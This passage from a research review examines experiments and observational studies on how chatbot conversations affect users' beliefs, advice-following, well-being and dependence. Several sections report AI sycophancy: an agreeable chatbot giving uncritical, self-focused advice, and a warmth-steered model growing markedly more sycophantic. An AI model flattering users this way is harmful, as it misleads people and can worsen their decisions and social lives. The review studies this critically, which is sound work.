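People who confide in chatbots usually do so more than once, so Ibrahim and colleagues designed their longest study around repeated conversations. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They discussed topics that could lead to bad decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical approval could do some harm.

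The agreeable chatbot's users felt better after the conversations and felt more understood by it over the weeks, even though it kept no memory between sessions. But compared with the neutral chatbot's users, they felt no better understood by other people and were no more open to being wrong. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 vs. 5.70 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.20), though they spent as much time with others.

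The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory, so the result needs replicating. They attribute the drop to users comparing people with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on average. For users of the agreeable chatbot, this gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The researchers did not randomise how understood users felt, so this mediation analysis leaves doubt about whether the narrower gap caused the drop. If it did, Daniel might enjoy his sister's phone calls less without making fewer of them, and a count of his calls would miss the change.

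The agreeable chatbot's users also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. These intentions don't necessarily show that it led them to change, because people can easily intend to follow advice that supports what they already want to do. If Daniel wants a quiet evening at home and his chatbot recommends one, he may follow the advice without changing what he does. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the agreeable chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice.

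Using a chatbot repeatedly can also change how people see it, even when its behaviour stays much the same. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Their ratings of how competent, useful and close the model seemed changed mainly because of repeated use, rather than because of whether it had personal information about them. A company that added a memory feature and then saw these ratings rise over a week could easily overestimate the feature's effect.

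### Whether people follow the advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked people whether they had followed a chatbot's advice. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team recruited 2,302 British adults, most of whom spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice.

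This figure is less surprising given that 59.5% of the comparison group, who had only talked about hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Discussing a personal problem raised the figure by 16 percentage points. Some people in the hobby group had presumably tried a book or a game the chatbot suggested, which takes far less effort than confronting a manager. Giving the model background information about the person raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

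People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Of those who rated their problem as very serious, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the rate was about the same for advice with large or lasting consequences. This would be alarming if the advice were often bad, but in this study it rarely was. A filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and only 0.09% of the model's messages contained such advice.

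Following the advice did not leave people better off than talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about something unpleasant. At the follow-up there was no difference. The researchers also found no evidence that the advice had harmed a subset of people, since about 6% to 8% of every group had developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or had become reliably worse.

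Within each group, people who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they had not. But this was equally true for advice about hobbies and advice about personal problems. Acting on almost any suggestion might help people, or those who were already prepared to change might be more likely both to act and to feel better. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped for and answered favourably about both following the advice and feeling better.

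Every group in the study had a conversation, so it can't show whether talking to GPT-4o about anything was better than not talking to it. It also tested only one conversation with a general-purpose model. Two of the researchers had ties to Limbic, which sells a purpose-built alternative, although they reported a small benefit from personalisation as well as the disappointing overall result.

Another weakness of self-reported action is that users can count almost anything as following the advice. If a chatbot suggests that Daniel be more open with his friends, he might count a text message saying he is busy. Asking whether he went to the dinner on Friday and how long he stayed would leave less room for interpretation. The researcher should also know what Daniel would probably have done without the advice, which is why the hobby group is useful.

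In some areas, researchers can measure behaviour without relying on people's own accounts. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) describes a trial in a university dormitory in Beijing that tested whether a chatbot's weekly messages led students to save electricity and hot water. The students reported their use to the chatbot each day, but the main outcomes came from electricity meters and billing records for showers. Researchers could also check how far the students' reports differed from the meter readings. A meter can't show whether someone has apologised to a friend, but researchers could ask the friend.

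Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice, so the reasons a chatbot gives can matter, as well as how pleasant it is.

### Changing beliefs by disagreeing

The best evidence that a chatbot can change people's minds by disagreeing with them comes from research on conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a language model had reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen themselves. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments, which are large effects for this kind of belief. Many psychologists had assumed that people held such beliefs to meet emotional or social needs, and that evidence would not change them.

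The same three researchers have since repeated the experiment and removed its ingredients one at a time. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model condensed this into one statement, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot that argued against the theory, and rated the statement again. Across 1,290 people in the first experiment, the average falls in belief included:

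| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Usual version, with evidence and arguments | 10.9 |
| The chatbot aims to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers warn people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The chatbot may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

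Only the last version, without facts, was clearly weaker. The chatbot still told people the theory was false, but it relied more on stories and on appeals to consider the people the belief might hurt. If people had lowered their ratings mainly to please the chatbot, this version should have worked nearly as well as the others. Politeness may still explain part of the 3.8 points.

In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the usual conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic, so regression to the mean explains very little of the effect. A single tailored message reduced belief by 11.8 points. People who distrusted AI changed their minds somewhat less than those who trusted it, but still substantially. People whose friends and family shared the belief did not change reliably less than others.

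After the usual conversation in the second experiment, average belief was still 65.9 out of 100, and only 23% of those who had started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. People who had found earlier counterarguments weak were harder to persuade. The first experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between an altered version and the usual one only if the alteration removed more than half the effect, so a debate or a warning might still make a modest difference.

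The new experiments also measured belief immediately after the conversation. The 2024 paper's title calls the change durable, but the later comparison of ingredients can't show which of them make a change last. A fact might affect someone's belief for months, or only for a few days until a friend rebuts it.

The debate result is compatible with the advice not to argue with drinkers, because the situations differ in two ways. Someone discussing the moon landings can concede a point about shadows without admitting a personal failing, whereas a drinker who hears that he drinks too much is defending his own conduct. The chatbot in the debates also knew far more about the subject than most of the people it talked to. Daniel can't concede the point without admitting a personal failing, and his chatbot doesn't know far more about the subject than he does.

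### People who already know they should change

Most smokers know that smoking is bad for them, so more facts may not help much. Several research teams have instead built chatbots for people who are ambivalent about changing a habit. Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, tested one with about two dozen adults who meant to eat better within six months but not within the next 30 days. Each person talked for up to ten minutes to a language model without special instructions and, separately, to the same model with example dialogues and instructions based on motivational interviewing.

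To counter the model's tendency to agree, the researchers also instructed it to raise the downsides of unhealthy eating. One participant recalled being asked how a sugar addiction fitted with the kind of person they wanted to be. The participant found the question uncomfortable but said it made them take the problem more seriously.

After both conversations, people gave higher ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, of how likely they were to change their diet immediately. The increase was reliably larger with the counselling version. Their knowledge of diet and their views of its risks and benefits did not change reliably. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, evidence produced most of the effect. This difference suggests that ambivalent people may lack a reason to start now rather than information.

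But the evidence for that is weak. The measure of intention was a single question, asked straight after the chat, and nobody checked what participants ate. The participants also shared their screens over a video call so that the researchers could watch the conversation live, which probably made them reluctant to say that they planned to do nothing about their sugar habit.

Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, waited a week. Their chatbot, MIBot, talked to 106 smokers, who rated themselves from 0 to 10 before the conversation, after it and a week later:

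| Rating | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The rise in confidence lasted, which is encouraging because confidence predicts quitting better than the other two ratings. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers had picked these smokers from a group of 159 largely because their confidence was low, so some of the increase is probably regression to the mean. Readiness to quit now, the rating closest to an actual attempt, was not reliably higher after a week.

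MIBot's technique was excellent by the usual standards. An automatic coder judged 98% of its remarks to be consistent with motivational interviewing, a higher share than in a set of good human sessions. But in human counselling, good technique is only weakly linked to clients' later behaviour, so this score adds little evidence that the smokers will quit.

*Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a Chinese hospital that followed patients long enough to see a difference between what they wanted and what they did. All 93 patients had alcohol use disorder and received the usual treatment, and 47 also had ten sessions with a rule-based virtual therapist. Craving rose in both groups after they left hospital, but it rose by about two points less on a 10-point scale in the group with the virtual therapist, at one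 month and at three months.

Fewer of that group had relapsed after one month, but after three months the two groups did not differ. The one-month result is fragile because the researchers counted everyone they could not reach as having relapsed, and the benefit did not hold up under some of their other ways of handling the missing patients. With so few people, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit at three months. Still, measuring only craving would have made the treatment look more successful than measuring drinking did. The patients could use the app only in hospital, so they did not have it when they were near a bar after leaving.

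Larger collections of trials suggest that chatbots can help people stop smoking. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* cites a meta-analysis of five randomised trials in which people with a chatbot were 1.29 times as likely as the comparison groups to have quit for six months. If 10 in 100 people would have quit anyway, about 13 in 100 would quit with a chatbot.

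The five trials had 58,796 participants. *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction* lists one trial with 57,214 smokers, which compared an app with and without a chatbot. If that trial is one of the five, it supplied 97% of the participants. It was also designed to measure short-term quitting, so the evidence at six months may be weaker than it looks from the total.

*A Narrative Review of Alcohol Prevention Interventions Among Older Adults* describes a trial that compared a Facebook chatbot with an eight-module app for reducing drinking. Both groups cut down by about one drink per drinking day. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the reduction either product caused.

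### From intentions to acts, and from facts to the self

The experiments differ in how close they get to a lasting change in someone's life:

| Experiment | Main outcomes | Last measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | Straight after | Disapproving chatbot |
| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Straight after | Unrelated chat |
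| Bak and colleagues | Intention to change diet | Straight after | Plain chatbot |
| Ali and colleagues | Confidence of quitting smoking | One week | None |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Reported advice-following, well-being | Two to three weeks | Chat about hobbies |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, longest study | Preferred source of advice, views of self and others | Three weeks | Neutral, challenging or no chatbot |
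| Li and colleagues | Craving, relapse | Three months after discharge | Usual treatment |

The clearest effects appeared within minutes of a conversation. Effects over weeks were small, absent or limited to some outcomes. This doesn't prove that effects fade, because the experiments measured such different things, but it is a good reason not to assume they last.

Intentions are still worth recording. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, people who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were considerably more likely to report later that they had. But both answers came from the same person, and someone who likes to seem consistent may wrongly remember following the advice.

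It is less clear how far the conspiracy experiments apply to what people believe about themselves. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot can shift a person's view of their own conduct, at least for a few minutes. But Costello and colleagues conclude that their chatbot worked mainly by supplying relevant evidence, and a language model's only evidence on whether Daniel's friends find him dull is his own account, which he gives in the evening after he has turned them down.

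The chatbot would first have to ask him for the facts. He might remember that a friend kept him talking until midnight at the birthday party, and the chatbot could then ask how that fits with being dull. A single prepared message worked nearly as well as a conversation against conspiracy theories, but it would probably do much worse here, because nobody could write it without knowing about the party. He would have to go to a dinner to get the rest of the evidence.

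His claim that he prefers solitude is harder still to test with evidence, because Daniel himself is the main authority on what he enjoys.

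## Month-long experiments on dependence

Daniel may know best what he enjoys, but he has never tried to give up his evening chats, so he doesn't know whether he could. Researchers have begun to run experiments long enough for such a habit to form. How they define dependence strongly affects the results, and questionnaires that measure it differ from one another much more than depression questionnaires do.

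### What dependence questionnaires ask

Many of the scales use ideas from addiction research. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* explains that researchers have adapted questionnaires about smartphones or social media, or written new questions about craving, withdrawal and loss of other interests. These questions can mix up reliance on a chatbot as a tool with reliance on it for company. A student with an essay due in the morning and Daniel, who wants to tell someone about his day, might both agree that they feel anxious when ChatGPT is down.

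Other scales measure emotional reliance. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people. Its 15 items cover emotional closeness, social substitution (talking to an AI instead of people) and normative regard (treating an AI with respect or moral concern). Only social substitution is close to dependence, because someone who feels fond of a chatbot and thanks it every night could score high on the other two without having given anything up.

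Researchers can also ask people how sad they feel when the conversations end, or study what happens when a company changes its product. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update alters their AI companion's personality. But grief alone doesn't show dependence. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a support service, and patients can be upset when a good therapist retires. How long the distress lasts and whether it disrupts the person's life matter more.

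Researchers can use the Lubben scale to find out whether a chatbot displaces other people. Its six questions cover how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with and could turn to. Contact could rise or fall. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) suggests that people who see a chatbot as humanlike may carry over the behaviour they practise with it, whether considerate or antisocial, to their dealings with people.

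The easiest way to test willingness to stop is to offer people a choice in which they must give something up. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites an experiment with young adults in Bogotá in which using generative AI was, under some conditions, more rewarding than money. Such choices are harder to fake than answers on a form. But a person may sensibly prefer a useful tool to a small payment, so the choice shows how much they value the tool but not whether they have lost control over using it.

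Two studies of "AI dependence" may have little in common. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers often used "dependence", "addiction" and "reliance" interchangeably, and that many papers used questionnaires that did not match their own definitions. One study of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and more than half used college or university students, so they provide little evidence about how dependence develops in someone like Daniel.

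### Regular use, attachment and addiction

Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, proposes distinguishing trust, reliance, attachment and dependence. Trust is an expectation that the AI is competent or safe, reliance is handing over a task or a judgement to it, and attachment is emotional closeness to it. Yan reserves "dependence" for cases where people have trouble controlling their use or where that use harms their lives. By that standard, Daniel could trust his chatbot, rely on it for advice and feel close to it without being dependent.

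The amount of use can't show whether someone is dependent on a chatbot either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how a person copes with distress.

Psychologists also use "attachment" in a stricter sense than fondness. In attachment theory, which began with research on infants and their parents, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure and feels distress at separation. The person turns to the figure when upset (a "safe haven") and finds it easier to go out and explore with the figure's support (a "secure base"). *Human-AI attachment* describes a dispute over whether research on AI should keep to this definition.

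In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied the strict definitions to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Use counts as problematic only if people lose control over the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite conflict and real harm, so turning to a chatbot for reassurance is not enough by itself.

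The review is not exhaustive, and the researchers had to rebuild part of it after losing the records of their original search. Its conclusion is also about what the 12 studies can establish, so some users may still be attached or addicted. Still, the review gives a good reason to check which of the four functions a study measured. Daniel's chatbot is clearly a safe haven, since he turns to it after every invitation. If it were also a secure base, he would find it easier to go to the dinner.

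### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

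*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the later version of the paper, found that none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. The first finding comes from the randomised comparison, but the second is only a correlation, because people decided how long to chat.

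The correlation between heavy use and loneliness could arise because heavy use makes people lonelier or because lonely people use the app more. It is still a useful warning sign. A company could reasonably ask its heaviest users how they are doing, without assuming that the app caused their problems.

The paper's first version reported that voice chatbots seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that the advantage shrank among heavy users. Because participants chose how much to talk, this result is weaker evidence than a simple comparison of the voice and text groups, which the researchers assigned. The later version's finding of no significant effect is safer to rely on.

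Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks with ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than four weeks without it. It shows only that giving the chatbot a voice, or steering people towards personal topics, made no detectable difference. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, though the correlation they report with heavy use doesn't make the product look good.

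### Turning friendliness up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's manner much more precisely. They wanted to compare cooler, more formal replies with "relationship-seeking" ones, in which a chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences and shows a personal interest in the user.

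They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose inner workings anyone can inspect and alter. While such a model works on a reply, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers added another list, a steering vector, partway through this process:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, they used nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The method is related to the preference training that Chen and colleagues used on their counselling models, but it adjusts only the vector and leaves the model unchanged. Adding the vector makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. The number λ sets how much of the vector is added or, when λ is negative, subtracted. At +1, the chatbot might tell Daniel that it had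 been looking forward to hearing from him, while at −1 it might list some polite ways to decline an invitation.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. In simulated conversations where the user asked the chatbot halfway through to change its manner, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. Participants therefore couldn't easily change the manner of the chatbot they had been given.

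Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. Participants used versions between −1 and +1, so the difference they saw was presumably smaller, but some of the effects may have come from the chatbot being more agreeable rather than friendlier.

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five values of λ, to personal topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

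The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not reliable) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.53 | Gap shrank |
| Feeling connected to and understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
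| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

The mood gain was small and faded. Mood after conversations fell by 0.12 points per session with the relationship-seeking versions. It fell by 0.04 points per session with the others, a decline that could be due to chance. If both declines were steady, the advantage of the relationship-seeking versions shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth.

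None of this led to lasting benefit. Before and after the month, participants completed short questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. On a combined score for emotional health, the two kinds of chatbot differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a tiny effect in either direction. The difference in social health was 0.04, which was not reliable either.

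People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. They did no worse than people who had only one session, so the researchers suggest they missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed. That is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. The participants were ordinary adults, many of whom had few symptoms that could improve. The trial tested a general chatbot, not one built around a course of therapy.

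### Liking it less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two normally go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants found the chatbot after each conversation, and wanting mainly by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They paid participants to come back, so they could not use attendance to measure wanting.

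On average, the relationship-seeking versions became less engaging while sadness at the end of each week grew. Most of that growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and it may well be normal to feel sad when a pleasant month-long routine ends. But that sadness should have affected every group, and the increase was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions.

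The researchers also tested whether people would act on the feeling by letting them say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time, and 44% did. Those people reported much more sadness than the rest (65.6 points against 35.9). People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, though this comparison wasn't randomised. On average, relationship-seeking versions did not produce more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, so the behavioural test only partly supports the questionnaire results. Many people could also have said goodbye out of politeness.

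For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal that dependency is forming. This does not show that 23% of people became dependent. Based on the published figures, wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. If the two changes were independent, about 28% of people would show both (0.68 × 0.41), more than the 23% who did. Chance alone will also put some people in this group, because each person gave only four weekly ratings of sadness.

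Comparing the randomised groups gives better evidence, since chance alone should produce the pattern equally often in each. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also personal instead of political, it was one more for every 11. Daniel's chats are personal and his chatbot is friendly, so the second figure fits him better. But the trial ended after four weeks, so it can't show whether people with this pattern later lost control of their use or saw less of their friends.

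Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship peaked at a friendliness level of λ = 0.5 and were lower at +1, where people may have found the chatbot overbearing. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, and the typical model from 2025 scored about 0.28. A developer who made such a model a little warmer would move it towards the level at which people became most attached.

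### What memory adds

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people clearly noticed when a chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to their attachment and none to their emotional or social health. Memory did shift people slightly towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. Friendly versions without memory also seemed more personalised than cool ones, so warmth may create much of the same impression as memory.

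Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice compared two ways of personalising a chatbot. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a long survey they had filled in beforehand, and a third group's received no information about them.

Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how they shared information and responded to advice, though the effects varied with the method. The researchers also found that seeking advice from an AI can change how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. This deserves a longer study, because reliance on a chatbot would be harmful if it replaced support from other people, and five days is too short to see whether Daniel actually stops phoning his sister.

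The study includes a test of over-reliance. Participants asked the chatbot for new uses for a household object, believing that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ideas. Some of its suggestions were impossible, so anyone who accepted them had trusted the chatbot against their own interests. The test measures uncritical reliance on advice without asking people how they feel about the chatbot, but someone could pass it and still depend on the chatbot emotionally.

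### A good alliance or growing dependence

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the questions about feeling connected and understood resemble the bond statements on alliance questionnaires. The relationship-seeking versions scored about 10 points higher on these questions, and their users were more eager to seek AI companionship again. A company that looked only at bond and return visits would have chosen those versions, although their users' health was no better.

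Suppose that over a month Daniel's bond score rises from 3.8 to 4.6 and he goes from three chats a week to one every night. He might be working hard on his fear of company with a helper he trusts, as patients sometimes see a therapist more often during a difficult stretch. Or he might be losing the ability to sit through an evening without reassurance. Both explanations predict the same two numbers, so a researcher needs measurements on which they differ:

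| Measurement | If the alliance is good | If dependence is growing |
|---|---|---|
| A planned week without the chatbot | He misses it but manages | He gives up early, or his sleep or work suffers |
| Contact with other people | Steady or increasing | Falling, or less satisfying |
| What he does after a chat | Tries something they discussed | Feels relieved and stays in |
| Usefulness, rated separately from liking | Stays high | Falls while he finds it harder to stay away |
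| Symptoms and daily functioning | Improve over the following weeks | Stay the same or get worse |

The planned break is the most direct test because it shows what happens when a user stops, rather than asking him to guess. Researchers can randomly choose who takes the break and when, so that they don't mistake a bad week at work for withdrawal. Angelucci and colleagues came close to this when they took Mindsurf away from randomly chosen women, who did no worse than those who kept it, though few were still using it by then. A break would be unsafe for someone in crisis with nobody else to talk to, and a user halfway through a helpful course of exercises might have a bad week because that help stopped. Researchers should also check whether the distress fades and whether the person finds other ways to cope.

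Counting Daniel's contacts with other people is safer but can miss a change in how much he values those contacts. For example, users of Ibrahim and colleagues' agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives but spent no less time with others. Researchers should ask about both time and satisfaction, and about the reasons for any change, since Daniel might see his friends less because two of them have had babies.

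His behavior after a chat would show whether the chatbot works as a secure base or only as a safe haven. If he tells it that he is nervous about Friday and then goes, the comfort has helped him do something he was afraid of. If he cancels instead, the comfort has made it easier not to go, though his bond score could be 4.6 in either case.

He might also easily pass the break test by going a week without the chatbot, sleeping well and feeling fine. He would not be dependent on it, but he could still have turned down every invitation that month.

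## Observation of people already using chatbots

In observational studies, researchers record what users do and report without deciding who gets a chatbot. They can study people like Daniel, who was not assigned his chatbot or told what to discuss with it, and who has used it for longer than most experiments last. Some researchers send questionnaires through an app, while others interview users, read their posts on public forums or analyse their saved conversations.

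Observation can also reveal rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 5,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have about an 82% chance of seeing no cases, whereas a company with a million users would have about 200. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those users would have come to harm anyway. The same problem applies to benefits: if Daniel started accepting invitations in the spring, the chatbot might have helped, or he might have had a better winter than usual. He also chose to start using the chatbot and to keep using it, and he would choose whether to answer a survey. Each of these choices can make the users in a study differ from everyone else.

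### Two studies of Ash

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash. All of them had at least moderate depression or anxiety at the start. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a later revision extends the follow-up to a year. The average scores were:

| Measure | Start (299 people) | Six weeks (217) | Ten weeks (159) | Twelve months (185) |
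|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 15.45 | 10.78 | 10.21 | 9.41 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 13.06 | 9.46 | 9.41 | 8.91 |
| Behavioural activation (higher is better) | 15.64 | 22.42 | 23.86 | 23.73 |
| Loneliness | 11.95 | 10.77 | 10.69 | 10.68 |

Hull and colleagues found that depression had fallen after ten weeks, with an effect size of 0.93. They compared people with themselves at the start, so this figure includes natural recovery and regression to the mean. It is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.31 that Sohn and colleagues found across randomised trials.

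The Therabot trial gives a rough idea of how much people improve without a chatbot. Like the Ash study, it recruited American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and its depressed participants started at about the same score as Ash's users. Those on the waiting list improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks, while Ash's users improved by 5.24 points in ten. Hull and colleagues compare the 34% improvement among Ash's users with the 16% typical of comparison groups in therapy trials. But Therabot's waiting list improved by about 27%, and by that comparison much less of the improvement would be due to Ash.

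The averages also combine very different results. The researchers grouped participants by how their scores changed and classed 57% as non-responders, 37% as improving and 6% as improving rapidly. After two weeks, the non-responders rated their alliance with Ash at about 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 in the improving group and 4.4 in the rapidly improving group. A better early alliance was therefore associated with a better result, as in human therapy, though some people may have rated Ash highly because they already felt better. The non-responders' rating was still slightly above Woebot's average of 3.36, which suggests that people can report a reasonable alliance with a chatbot that isn't helping them much.

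Greater use was associated with better outcomes, as Hull and colleagues say in their abstract, but only among people who were improving. For each standard deviation of extra use within a two-week period, depression scores improved by about 2 points among rapid improvers and half a point among other improvers, but worsened by 0.8 points among non-responders, who were the majority. Heavy use was therefore not a reliable sign of progress. The result for non-responders doesn't show that Ash harmed them, since people may talk to a chatbot more during a bad fortnight.

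About two thirds of the participants did not use Ash in the second half of the year, yet the average scores stayed down. These participants may have learned something lasting, as Angelucci and colleagues think the women with Mindsurf did, or they may have recovered for other reasons. The study left out anyone who never answered a second questionnaire, so it misses people who tried Ash once and gave up.

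The study also provides little evidence about people in danger, because the researchers excluded anyone with a psychotic disorder or active suicidal thoughts. Ash's software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for possible crisis content, and clinicians confirmed that it had directed all of those users to suitable help. They found no missed crises in a random check of 1,200 sessions. That is reassuring, but a check of this size could easily miss a failure that occurs once in 2,000 sessions.

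The second study is larger and shorter. Van Swearingen and colleagues analysed 1,284 users who joined between January and June 2026 and answered single questions about their lives at the start and four weeks later. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02, both on scales from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with relationships rose from 4.50 to 5.03 on a scale from 1 to 9. Users also spent more days outside the home. All these increases were small, with effect sizes between 0.14 and 0.26.

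Regression to the mean could explain these gains. The researchers cite an international average of 6.7 for life satisfaction, and the correlation between users' first and second answers was about 0.53. If Ash's users were ordinary people who happened to sign up at a low point, their next score would be about 6.7 − 0.53 × (6.7 − 4.96), or 5.8, without any help. That rise is bigger than the one the researchers reported. The calculation overstates the effect, because people who look for a mental health app are probably less satisfied than average most of the time, but even half the calculated rise would account for most of the reported change.

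The sample consisted of people who were still answering questions after four weeks, and the paper does not report how many others filled in only the first questionnaire. The typical participant spent 39 hours in the app over those weeks, compared with 20 hours for the typical user in a random sample of 1,000 who had opened Ash at least once in their fourth week. Neither group includes people who left before the fourth week.

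Users' agreement with the statement that they and Ash were working towards agreed goals rose from 3.38 to 3.64. Woebot's users had averaged 3.54 on a nearly identical statement within five days, so this single question provides no evidence that Ash's free conversation gave people a stronger sense of shared goals than Woebot's script did.

Although the average answer to the question about special abilities did not change, a fair number of users could have been harmed. If 13 of the 1,284 users (1%) had become grandiose and moved up two points on the four-point scale, the average would have risen by only 0.02, which is too little to detect. Users who became seriously unwell might also have stopped answering.

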